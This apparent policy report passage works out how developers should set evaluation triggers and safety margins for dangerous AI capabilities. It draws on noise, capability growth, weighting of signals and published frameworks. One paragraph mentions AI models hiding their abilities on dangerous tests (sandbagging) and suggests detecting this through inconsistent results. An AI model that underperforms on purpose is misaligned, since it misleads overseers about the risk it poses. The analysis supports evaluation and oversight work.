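| 20 | 4.8% | 52 | 35 | 16.5 hours |
| 100 | 1.0% | 48 | 25 | 11.6 hours |
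| 1,000 | 0.1% | 45 | 14 | 7.8 hours |

If the test is good, the exact value of k has little effect on the trigger. Raising k from 20 to 100 lowers the trigger by only three or four networks, while tripling the noise at the same k lowers it by 17.

Uncertainty about the danger level has the same effect as noise in the test. Suppose the risk model's estimate of the danger level is 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviations of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so s rises from 5 to √(5² + 10²), or about 11, and the trigger at k = 20 falls from 52 to about 41. The calculation can therefore account for the dispute over the inputs to a risk model, so there is no need to lower the danger level as well.

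A known bias shifts the trigger by the same amount. If weak elicitation lowers scores by 15 points on average, a model at the danger level of 60 will typically score 45, and the trigger drops from 52 to about 37. If the size of the bias is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the trigger drops to about 29. A developer that knows its elicitation is weak but leaves the trigger at 52 would miss most models that are just over the danger level.

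The prior can move the trigger in either direction. Suppose that, based on earlier models, the developer expects the new one to reach 40, with a standard deviation of 10. With a good test (s = 5), the trigger at k = 20 rises from 52 to 56, because a high score is now more likely to be luck. If the developer had expected 70, the trigger would fall to 48. In both cases, the strong prior changes the decision only for scores within about 4 points of 52.

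With a poor test (s = 15), the developer's prior expectation largely determines the trigger. If the developer expects 40, the trigger rises from 35 to about 60, as high as it would be with no margin. If it expects 70, it should act whatever the score. Relying on prior knowledge is right when the test is weak, but it lets a developer that wants to release its model justify doing so by claiming to have expected a low score all along. A flat prior is the safer default unless the developer wrote down its expectation, with reasons, before the test. Kaur's reporting template for safety tests calls for developers to publish both the cost ratio and the prior odds.

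### Who has to prove what

Two developers with the same data and the same standard of confidence can make opposite decisions if they put the burden of proof on different sides. Suppose a model breaks into 55 of the 100 networks, s is 5 and the danger level is 60. The model has about a 16 percent chance of being over the danger level. A developer that holds a model back only if it is 95 percent sure of danger needs a score of at least 68 to do so, so it releases this one. A developer that releases a model only if it is 95 percent sure of safety needs a score of 52 or less, so it holds this one back.

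The two rules disagree about every score between 52 and 68. With the poorer test (s = 15), they disagree about every score between 35 and 85, which is half the scale. If somebody has to prove danger, a developer with a bad test can release almost anything, whereas having to prove safety would delay that developer's models and give it a reason to build a better test.

Choosing a burden of proof means choosing k, the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. A company that acts only when it is 95 percent confident that a model crosses the threshold is treating a miss as one nineteenth as bad as a false alarm. That may be right for a speeding ticket, but it is hard to defend for a model that could help attack hospitals. If the company instead releases a model only when it is 95 percent confident that the model is safe, it is treating a miss as 19 times as bad. The statement "we found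 no evidence that the model crosses the threshold" can leave unclear which standard the company used, even though the two weightings differ by a factor of 361.

Proving safety can take a lot of evidence. Kaur calculates how much for tests that count harmful answers, such as a test of whether a filter works. If missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds before the test are even, a test with no harmful answers must cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100 to justify proceeding. To distinguish a model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts from one that does so half as often, the developer needs 915 independent prompts. To distinguish a rate of 0.01 percent from half that rate, it needs about 92,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. Even if a model refuses all of them, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high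 as 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

A test can be small if it reliably distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of experts who adapt their attacks as they go would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Each failed attempt then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine, so three failures meet the hundredfold standard, provided that the experts carry no information from one attempt to the next. To know the 90 percent figure, though, the developer has to try the same procedure on a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models for comparison, but almost none report how often the procedure succeeds against them.

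### Can anyone know k?

One might object that the rule only replaces the problem of choosing a trigger with the problem of estimating k. Nobody knows whether a miss is 20 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm, so a trigger calculated from k only looks scientific.

But every trigger implies some k, whether or not the developer has thought about it. A developer that acts only when its best estimate reaches the danger level treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. The trigger of 40 networks implies a k of about 10 if s is 15, and about 20 if s is 12. If s were really 5, with no other uncertainty, it would imply a k of more than 30,000. If the developer finds that absurd, either its margin is too wide or the margin also covers weak elicitation, growth between tests or doubts about the danger level, in which case the developer should say so.

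Nobody can apply this check to a framework without a numerical trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for naming the biology benchmarks it would use without saying what accuracy would be concerning. That developer can therefore choose its k after seeing the score.

A rough estimate of k is often enough. For any k between 10 and 100, the trigger for the good network test stays between 48 and 53. Suppose that a false alarm delays a release and costs the developer and its customers $50 million, and that an attack causes $1 billion in damage. If every miss led to an attack, k would be 20. If only one in ten did, the expected damage from a miss would be $100 million and k would be 2. To do this calculation, people who disagree about k have to say whether they disagree about the damage, its probability or the cost of delay.

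Some of the disagreement will be about values. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, in discussing which companies should face outside audits, that stakeholders differ in how many false positives and false negatives they will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits on harm to the public. The same reasoning applies to setting k, since a miss mostly harms people outside the company.

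The objection is stronger for the worst catastrophes. If a miss could start a pandemic, k might be a million, and the formula would put the trigger 4.75 standard deviations below the danger level. Nobody knows the errors of an AI evaluation well enough to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance, so a wider margin doesn't solve the problem. For such risks, the developer should keep the strong safeguards unless it has a different kind of evidence, such as a trial showing that people with the model fail at an essential step.

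### The cost of false alarms

A low trigger produces many false alarms, and their harm is easy to overlook because it consists largely of missed benefits. A model that could help terrorists develop toxins might also help scientists develop medicines, so delaying it needlessly could delay those medicines too. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. A k based only on the developer's own losses will therefore be too high if the delayed model would have been very useful to others.

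OIML's example of a resistor factory shows that even a narrow guard band can cause many false alarms. Of every 100 resistors the machine makes, 90 meet the specification. The factory measures them all and uses a guard band a quarter as wide as the ISO default. It ships 84, of which about 1 percent are bad, down from 10 percent without inspection. But seven of the 16 it rejects are good. The factory accepts this loss because bad resistors cost it more.

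The proportion is higher for an AI model that only just reaches its trigger. With k = 20, such a model has a 95 percent chance of being under the danger level. If a developer delays five of them, there is a 78 percent chance that all five were under the danger level, even though the rule worked as intended. Outsiders may think the company keeps raising the alarm over nothing. Its own staff may press for a higher trigger, its competitors may decide that such commitments are not worth making, and people will take the next warning less seriously. A developer can protect its credibility by announcing in advance how many of its alarms it expects to be false.

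The developer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. In the example with a $1 billion attack, suppose every miss leads to an attack. If adding a filter costs $50 million, k is 20 and the developer should add it at a score of 52 or higher. If cancelling the release costs $500 million, k is only 2 and the developer should cancel at 58 or higher. Koessler and colleagues also suggest milder responses, such as notifying the board or the regulator, or running more evaluations. These cost little enough to start at a much lower score.

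Moving the trigger always reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a better test can reduce both. If the developer replaces its ten network designs with 100 independent ones, s falls from 15 to 5 and the trigger rises from 35 to 52. Most models that can break into about 40 networks then go ahead without a false alarm, and a model that can break into 65 is also less likely to score below the trigger by chance.

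## How large should the safety margin be when capabilities keep growing?

The 16.5-hour trigger allows only for noise in the test, so it suits a developer that just wants to know whether its model is over the 40-hour danger level on the day of the test. But the developer keeps improving its models, and when a score reaches the trigger, it may still have to build the safeguards. If it starts building them at 16.5 hours, it could have a model over the danger level before they are ready.

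### The four parts of a margin

A safety margin has to cover measurement error, weak elicitation, capability growth before the next test, and further growth while the developer installs safeguards.

Suppose the time horizon of a developer's models doubles every four months, and the developer tests every six months and needs three months to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just under the trigger, the next test six months later is over it, and the safeguards take another three months. By then the developer's models have improved for nine months, which is 2.25 doublings, or a factor of 4.8. Allowing for noise, at a cost ratio of 20, adds the 1.28 doublings calculated earlier. The total is 3.53 doublings, or a factor of about 11.5, so a danger level of 40 hours needs a trigger of about 3.5 hours.

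GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour horizon was below the noise-only trigger but is more than three times the new trigger. With these made-up figures, the developer would not yet have needed its safeguards but should already have been building them.

The example still assumes perfect elicitation. When METR changed the software around the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by about a third, or 0.43 doublings. If attackers could gain as much over the developer's own testers, the trigger would drop to about 2.6 hours. This part of the margin can be smaller for some risks than for others. Google DeepMind assumes that attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its testers do, but it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using AI for AI research, so for that risk it may also rely on how much its models speed up its own work.

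A model with published weights needs a wider margin because the developer cannot add safeguards later. The margin has to cover every improvement in prompts, tools and fine-tuning that anyone makes for as long as people use the model.

### Why growth adds up and noise doesn't

Expected growth always goes in one direction, so the developer adds six months of growth to the three months that follow, for nine months in total. The developer adds a known elicitation gap for the same reason. Two independent random errors combine as the root of the sum of their squares, because they can cancel out and are rarely at their worst together.

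The pace of growth is also uncertain. Suppose the developer expects 2.25 doublings in nine months, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The margin includes the expected 2.25 doublings in full. Combining the 0.5 with the 0.77 doublings of test noise gives √(0.77² + 0.5²), or about 0.92, and multiplying by 1.67 gives 1.53 doublings. The total margin is therefore 3.78 doublings, and the trigger is 2.9 hours.

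A developer that worked out a separate allowance for each random error and added them up would get a trigger of 1.9 hours, which is stricter than it intended. It would be more dangerous to put the expected growth under the square root as well, as if it were noise. That would give a margin of about 2.6 doublings and a trigger of 6.6 hours, leaving the developer too little time whenever growth went as expected.

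The trigger depends heavily on how fast capability grows. If capability doubled every three months instead of four, the original trigger of 3.5 hours would fall to about 2 hours. If it doubled every six months, the trigger would rise to 5.8 hours.

### What faster tests and ready-made safeguards save

The developer can't do much about the field's pace of progress, but it can test more often and prepare its safeguards earlier. The table keeps the danger level at 40 hours, the doubling time at four months and the noise margin at 1.28 doublings.

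| Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Growth to allow for | Whole margin | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.25 doublings | 11.5 times | 3.5 hours |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.5 doublings | 6.9 times | 5.8 hours |
| 6 months | none | 1.5 doublings | 6.9 times | 5.8 hours |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1 doubling | 4.9 times | 8.2 hours |
| 1 month | none | 0.25 doublings | 2.9 times | 13.9 hours |

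Saving a month on either testing or installation raises the trigger by about 19 percent, so the developer should start with whichever is cheaper.

Frequent tests are usually cruder. Suppose a quick monthly test has a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings instead of 0.77. If safeguards take three months to install, the trigger would be 5 hours. That is better than the 3.5 hours from a careful test every six months, but worse than the 5.8 hours from a careful test every three months. A developer can also combine the two kinds of test, running quick ones all the time and a careful one when a quick result looks high.

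Building safeguards in advance may waste money if the dangerous model arrives later than expected, but safeguards can take a long time to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that severe biological and cyber risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address before deployment.

A developer willing to halt development can also use a smaller margin, because its models don't improve during a halt. Under the template in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer halts frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities. In the example, this would limit growth during installation to four weeks and raise the trigger from 3.5 to about 5 hours. Since Anthropic has withdrawn its 2023 pledge to pause, its margins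 have to cover the growth that a pause would have prevented.

### When tests fall behind capability

So far we have assumed that the test is equally good at every level of ability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model for when it isn't. The model places all dangers on a single scale and orders tests by the level of danger they can detect. An AI system's true level, y_t, rises over time. Tests for levels above y_t never detect danger, so there are no false positives, but tests for levels below y_t may miss the danger.

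The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. It is a lower bound on the true level and can only err by being too low. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r, which is the rate at which they detect dangers along the scale. If r is the same everywhere, the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

P(ŷ ≤ y) = e^(−r × (y_t − y))

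This is the chance that all the tests between y and y_t miss. Three results follow from it:

- The bias: at high levels of danger, the estimate is too low by 1/r on average.
- The chance of having detected a crossing: once the system has passed a threshold y*, the chance that some test has shown it is 1 − e^(−r × (y_t − y*)). The time from the crossing to the first detection is the detection lag.
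- The chance of never detecting the crossing: this is e^(−r × (y_max − y*)), where y_max is the top of the scale.

If the sensitivity changes along the scale, r times the distance becomes a sum over the different stretches.

In their main example, Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5, and assume that AI systems become one level more dangerous per time step. They compare a good set of tests with one that is a quarter as sensitive. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 per level. They then repeat the comparison with a sensitivity of only 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources for harder tests.

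| | Good tests (r = 2) | Poor tests (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall of the estimate | 0.5 levels | 2 levels |
| Lag, same sensitivity throughout | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Chance of never detecting the crossing | almost none | 8% |
| Lag, few tests above level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |
| Chance of never detecting the crossing | 9% | 41% |

With the poor tests, evaluators miss four in ten crossings once the harder tests disappear. The average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 steps, but it includes only the crossings they detect. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings would think it was doing better than before.

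If the threshold lies well above level 6, both sets of tests have a more than 80 percent chance of missing the crossing. METR's task suite had a similar problem in May 2026, when its limit was 16 hours. A developer with a danger level of 40 hours could not have relied on it to show that a model had reached that level. A trigger of 3.5 hours lies in a range where the suite had plenty of tasks, which is another advantage of a wide margin.

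The formula also gives the margin needed when the tests' only error is to miss a capability. If the trigger is m levels below the threshold, the chance that a system reaches the threshold without any test detecting that it has passed the trigger is e^(−r × m). The margin m must be at least 3.04/r to keep this chance below the 4.8 percent from the cost-ratio rule. That is about 1.5 levels with the good tests and about 6 with the poor ones. The threshold is only 5 levels above the bottom of the scale, so no margin is wide enough with the poor tests, and the developer needs better ones.

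Bova and colleagues also simulate why tests might fall behind. In their model, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as competition grows. For a while the early tests keep the estimates accurate, and their bias shrinks. Just past the threshold, the tests run out and the estimate falls far below the true level. By then, the estimates' good record may have convinced people that they understand the danger well.

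Bova and colleagues recommend that developers divide a fixed budget for new tests between capability levels just above those their models have reached and levels around the threshold. The bias grows steadily if a developer tests only the former. A developer that tests only around the threshold can't see whether its models are trending towards it, and may set the threshold too high or prepare too late.

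They did not fit their model to real evaluations, and they concede that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real tests produce false positives, and nobody has measured their sensitivity as the model defines it. The percentages are therefore only illustrations. But any developer can check, without knowing r, whether it has enough tests around its trigger and its danger level.

### Margins in published frameworks

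The early frameworks spaced tests by computing power. In 2023, Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals of training compute, and its policy had the sixfold buffer that it later dropped. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also aimed for a safety buffer to cover the gap between tests.

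An interval measured in compute has an advantage over one measured in months, because the next test comes sooner if the developer trains faster. But compute is hard to convert into capability. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon takes three times as much effective compute. A sixfold increase would then produce 1.63 doublings. Google DeepMind would have needed a buffer of that size just for growth between tests, before allowing for noise or installation time. Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have covered less than half of the 3.53 doublings in the example. If each doubling took ten times as much compute, the same buffer would cover less than half as many doublings as it does at three times. Neither company published a conversion rate with its multiple.

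Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, is organised around risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" instead. Google DeepMind introduced its alert thresholds in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. They are designed to cover growth in capabilities between tests, and in version 3.1 they may combine test results with expert judgement and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually with new safeguards. If it finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead.

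That option is reasonable if the alert threshold was set too low. But a company in a hurry could use it every time, and outsiders couldn't easily tell, because Google DeepMind doesn't say how large its buffer is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 10 percent for the frequency of its tests, criticising it for leaving the buffer undefined and for making new tests depend on whether the company notices a jump in capability. By the time it does, the jump may be too large for its safeguards. Version 3.1 still has both features.

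METR's template is for developers whose models are well behind the best. In the first stage, which takes little effort, the developer runs public benchmarks and sets its triggers well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. On one benchmark about laboratory protocols, for instance, experts score 79 percent and GPT-4o scores 57 percent. The template leaves the trigger blank, but a developer that followed it would choose a number well under 57. A model that reaches the trigger needs a thorough evaluation but not yet new safeguards, so a false alarm at this stage leads only to extra testing.

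From then on, the developer repeats the thorough evaluation for every model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and at least every six months. The six-month rule catches improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for an existing model. Under the template, the developer also publishes two scores for each dangerous capability. The first, which corresponds to the danger level, is its best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. The second, which corresponds to the trigger, is a lower score below which it is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. Anyone can work out the margin from these two scores.

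In the EU, a margin is part of the Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The text in *AI Act Documents* has signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable by "incorporating a safety margin". This margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The examples for them include:

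- "capability improvements after the time of assessment";
- "under-elicitation of model evaluations", and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- safeguards that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts.

These cover growth, elicitation and measurement error, as well as the failure of safeguards, which the example above leaves out. The Code deals with installation time separately, by requiring signatories to act when a risk is unacceptable or when they can reasonably foresee that it soon will be.

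The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and METR's template for complying with it refers only to "appropriate safety margins". But signatories have to report to the EU's AI Office what margin they used and under what conditions their reasoning would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they generally have to update this report every six months. The AI Office can therefore compare companies' margins, which the public can't do as long as the reports stay confidential.

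### Early alarms and late ones

With average luck, a score reaches the 3.5-hour trigger about 14 months before the true horizon reaches 40 hours. The next scheduled test detects this within six months, and installing the safeguards takes three more. They are therefore ready five to eleven months before they are needed. During that time, customers put up with filters against a danger that doesn't exist yet, and may switch to competitors without such filters.

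The best argument against a wide margin is that a company's staff may ignore warnings that come too early. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing: staff dismiss the first warnings as false positives, then spend their limited time justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is close. A trigger that goes off a year early is easy to dismiss in this way.

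Scores reach the noise-only trigger of 16.5 hours about five months before the danger level. After the wait for the next test and three months of installation, the safeguards are ready between two months early and four months late. This assumes steady growth and a test that neither overestimates nor underestimates the model. If the test underestimates the model, the safeguards come even later.

When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a late alarm does more harm than an early one, so the wide margin is better if the developer can keep its staff from ignoring the alarm. An alarm at 3.5 hours means that the developer's models could be dangerous within nine months, so the developer should start building safeguards. The model that set off the alarm is almost certainly not dangerous yet, so finding that it is far below 40 hours does not prove the alarm wrong.

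The developer can also use two triggers. When a score reaches 3.5 hours, it starts building the safeguards and switches to monthly tests. Once the safeguards are ready, the frequent tests allow it to leave them off until a score reaches 13.9 hours. This spares customers up to about half a year of unnecessary filtering. If the test that sets off the first trigger comes almost too late, customers avoid no filtering, but they are no less safe than with a single trigger.

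Theft is an exception because a thief can take the weights months before the developer plans to turn on any safeguards, then keep improving the model. Security measures should therefore be in place as soon as they are ready.

### Forecasts and leading indicators

A forecast can replace part of the margin. Suppose the latest model scores 5 hours, which is three doublings below the danger level. At four months per doubling, the developer has 12 months before its models reach that level. Subtracting about five months for the noise margin of 1.28 doublings and three months for installing safeguards leaves about four. The developer should therefore start building safeguards within four months, whatever the date of the next test. If the doubling time were three months, it would have to start within about two.

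The trigger is now a date, so a long gap between tests matters less, because the developer starts on that date even without a new result. But the date depends on the assumed trend. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely heavily on past trends may be slow to recognise a turning point, even if their forecasts have been good so far. A fixed trigger is also easier to check, because outsiders only need to compare two numbers. With a date, a developer that wants more time can always find a slower trend to justify a later date.

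Under METR's template, a developer estimates before training begins how much compute its models would need to exceed each trigger. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must make the case that the next round of training won't take the model past a dangerous level without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve that case. This also covers a model that is already dangerous during training, which a test before release would catch too late.

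The EU Code requires signatories to set a margin and also to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They can give a range or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. If a company repeatedly reaches new tiers sooner than it forecast, the AI Office will have grounds to ask for a wider margin. Anthropic has gone further and declared its automated-research threshold met on the basis of expected progress.

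A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the danger arrives. Anterola and colleagues propose one for AI that speeds up a company's own research. They divide the gain in capability between two of the company's models by the time between them. The threshold is crossed when this rate is at least five times the baseline, measured over at least three months. A company that releases models more often than every three months compares its newest model with an older one.

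Waiting three months prevents a single good release from setting off the alarm, but capability can grow a lot in that time. In the example, if growth became five times as fast, capability would double about every 24 days. It would double 3.75 times during the three months needed to confirm the change, which is more than the margin of 3.53 doublings. A developer that depends on a fixed margin should therefore recalculate it after a much smaller acceleration. If growth became only twice as fast, the trigger would have to fall from 3.5 hours to about 45 minutes.

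## How should several imperfect signals be weighed together?

The calculations so far used one score at a time, but a developer has several signals, such as benchmarks, trials with human participants, reports from expert testers and the experience of its own staff, and they often disagree. In early 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its higher threshold for biological weapons. The model exceeded the limits on all six short computational biology tasks and beat human experts on another benchmark. But when experts used it to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, they still made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. The result would have caused concern only if the average had been below 1.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model had not reached the threshold.

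To reach such a conclusion, someone has to decide how much each result counts. Statistical methods can be used to set these weights as long as nobody tries to influence the signals.

### Weighting by precision

Suppose a benchmark estimates how many of 100 simulated networks a model can break into, with a standard deviation of 5. A team of expert testers estimates the same number with a standard deviation of 10. Both estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent. A weighted average of the two is most precise when each weight is inversely proportional to the square of that estimate's standard deviation, which gives the benchmark a weight of 0.8 and the experts 0.2. If the benchmark gives 40 and the experts say 60, the combined estimate is 44, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

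The errors are often related, however. If the experts use the same harness as the benchmark, weak elicitation lowers both results. With a correlation of ρ between the errors s₁ and s₂, the best weight for the first signal is

w₁ = (s₂² − ρ × s₁ × s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂)

and the second signal gets the rest. For errors of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, this is (4 − 1)/(5 − 2), or exactly 1, so the experts get no weight at all. With these numbers, whenever the benchmark is 3 points too low, the experts' estimate is also 3 points too low on average, with some extra noise on top. It is a blurred copy of the benchmark and adds nothing to it.

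At even higher correlations, the formula gives the second signal a negative weight. This is correct in theory because the second signal then exaggerates the shared error, so subtracting some of the signal cancels part of that error. But developers rarely know the correlation well enough for this to work, so leaving the signal out is safer. Making the errors less alike would be better still, for example by letting the experts choose their own tools and give their estimate before they see the benchmark score.

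### Ten benchmarks of one kind

The same problem limits how much a developer gains from running many similar benchmarks. If n benchmarks each have an error of s, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Ten benchmarks, each with an error of 5 points, would have a combined error of 1.6 points if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined error is 4.5 points, hardly better than a single benchmark's. Adding a team of experts to one benchmark then reduces the error slightly more than adding nine similar benchmarks, even if the experts' error is twice as large, provided that it is independent of the benchmark's.

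A bias that all ten share, such as weak elicitation, doesn't shrink at all.

Disagreement between different kinds of signals can also reveal a fault. If the errors in the benchmark and expert estimates are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of about 11 points. A gap of 30 points would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so a developer that sees one should find out which estimate is wrong before averaging them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, Zvi suggests using such disagreement to detect models that hide their abilities. Many tasks are related, so a poor result on a dangerous task looks suspicious if the model does well on similar harmless ones.

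### One alarm or all of them

A developer can set a trigger for each test and count the alarms instead of averaging the scores. It could act if any test raises an alarm, or only if all of them do. As tests are added, the first rule produces more false alarms and the second misses more dangerous models. If ten independent tests each have a false alarm rate of 5 percent, a safe model sets off at least one of them 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If five independent tests each detect 90 percent of dangerous models and all five must raise an alarm, the developer misses 41 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.9⁵).

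Rules in between can do much better. The table shows the results for five independent tests, each with both of these error rates.

| Alarms needed to act | False alarms among safe models | Misses among dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | almost none | 41% |

If half of all models are dangerous and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when at least two of the five tests raise an alarm. But the tiny miss rates assume that the tests err independently. If all five use the same harness, and it limits one dangerous model in ten so much that no test detects it, the developer will miss at least 10 percent of dangerous models under any of these rules.

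A developer that retests a model until it passes is in effect treating the model as dangerous only if every test raises an alarm. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of scoring below the trigger on each test, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts.

When the tests measure the same ability, counting alarms discards information that averaging the scores would keep. Suppose a model scores 53 on two independent network tests, each with an error of 5 points and a trigger of 52. Each score alone would set off an alarm. But the average of the two has an error of only 3.5 points, so it needs a smaller margin, and its trigger is 54. The average is 53, so the model is probably safe enough to proceed.

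Acting on an alarm from any one test makes more sense when the tests cover different routes to harm. A model that can break into hospital networks is dangerous even if it knows no biology. When the tests cover steps that an attacker can't skip, it makes sense to require an alarm from every test before acting. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and also get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. An attacker would need to do both, but the models could only do one or the other reliably.

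Anthropic also counts the best score achieved by any version of a model during training. In most of its automated tests of AI research, it runs 30 attempts and reports the best one. If the scores differed only by luck, with an error of 5 points, the best of 30 would be about 10 points too high on average. But using the best score is reasonable for a task such as speeding up a program, where luck matters less because the best attempt produces a program that really is that fast. On a multiple-choice test, the best score would mostly measure lucky guesses.

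### When developers respond to the weights

The statistical weights assume that the signals stay the same however much weight they get. But if a regulator or board acts on a combined score, the developer has a reason to work on whatever improves that score with the least effort. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the regulator or board) sets the terms, and the agent (the developer) acts under those terms and knows more than the principal.

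Under the informativeness principle, which the economist Bengt Holmström derived in 1979, the principal should give some weight to any signal, however noisy, that adds information about the agent's actions to what the other signals provide. This can include signals that the agent doesn't influence. Suppose a developer's new model scores 8 points lower than expected. If an old model whose ability hasn't changed also scores 8 points lower than it used to, the test has probably become harder. The regulator can't learn anything about the new model from the old model's score alone, but can use it to interpret the new model's score.

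Holmström's result concerns an agent with one kind of effort. In 1991, he and Paul Milgrom studied agents who divide their effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If the principal strongly rewards the measurable task, the agent neglects the rest, so a weak reward or none can be better. For example, a safety team might have 100 days to spend on a model's safeguards. It can train the model to refuse the questions on a known list or protect it against attacks nobody has tried yet. If the company's threshold depends only on the list, the team has a reason to spend all 100 days on it. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces a related problem to this work: rewarding success on a noisy or distorted measure also rewards luck and can encourage gaming.

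A precise signal that is easy to manipulate can therefore deserve less weight than a noisy one that is hard to manipulate. Suppose the benchmark and the experts again have independent errors of 5 and 10 points. Suppose also that if the regulator relied on the benchmark alone, the developer would lower the benchmark score by 25 points, for instance by putting less work into elicitation. With half the weight on the benchmark, each point is worth half as much to the developer, so assume it lowers the score by only 12.5 points. The developer can't influence the experts, and the regulator doesn't know that the benchmark score has shifted.

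| Weight on the benchmark | Developer lowers the benchmark by | Combined score falls by | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 points | 16 points | 4.5 points | 16.6 points |
| 0.5 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points | 5.6 points | 8.4 points |
| 0.35 | 8.8 points | 3.1 points | 6.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The statistically correct weight of 0.8 on the benchmark gives the worst result in the table, worse even than ignoring the benchmark. The best weight is about 0.35, so the experts now count for almost twice as much as a benchmark that is twice as precise. The experts lose this advantage if the developer can influence them too, for example by choosing lenient ones or giving them only a few days with the model. A regulator that knew the size of the shift could add it back, but it would have to know how hard the developer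 had tried to influence the benchmark.

### Thresholds tied to one number

A few developers have tied decisions to a single benchmark. Magic, which develops coding models, chose LiveCodeBench, a programming test. According to METR, which still quoted the rule in its December 2025 comparison, once a model scores above 50 percent, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic promises to halt development until they are.

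The 50 percent score in programming only determines when Magic must start looking for dangerous abilities. It doesn't show that a model can help with a biological weapon, which is one of the risks Magic lists. If the threshold is too low, Magic builds its evaluations earlier than necessary.

xAI, the developer of Grok, used numbers to decide whether it could release a model at all. In a draft from February, xAI (2025) gave 15 percent as an example of a limit for a virology test on which expert virologists average 22.1 percent. The framework that xAI (2025) published in August still listed the virology test but set no limit for it. It had two other limits:

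- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry in an internal test.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Meeting either threshold doesn't guarantee much. A model that answers 4 percent of restricted questions would pass, but if each rephrasing of a question had an independent 4 percent chance of success, a user who tried 20 rephrasings would probably get an answer. A model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK cases would also pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post on AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

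xAI didn't apply the honesty limit strictly either. When it assessed Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. As the post points out, the limit had no exception for coding models. The post adds that xAI did not say whether it had met its limit on restricted questions.

The xAI framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 includes neither limit among its criteria for accepting a risk. It refers instead to risk tiers, "appropriate safety margins" and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026).

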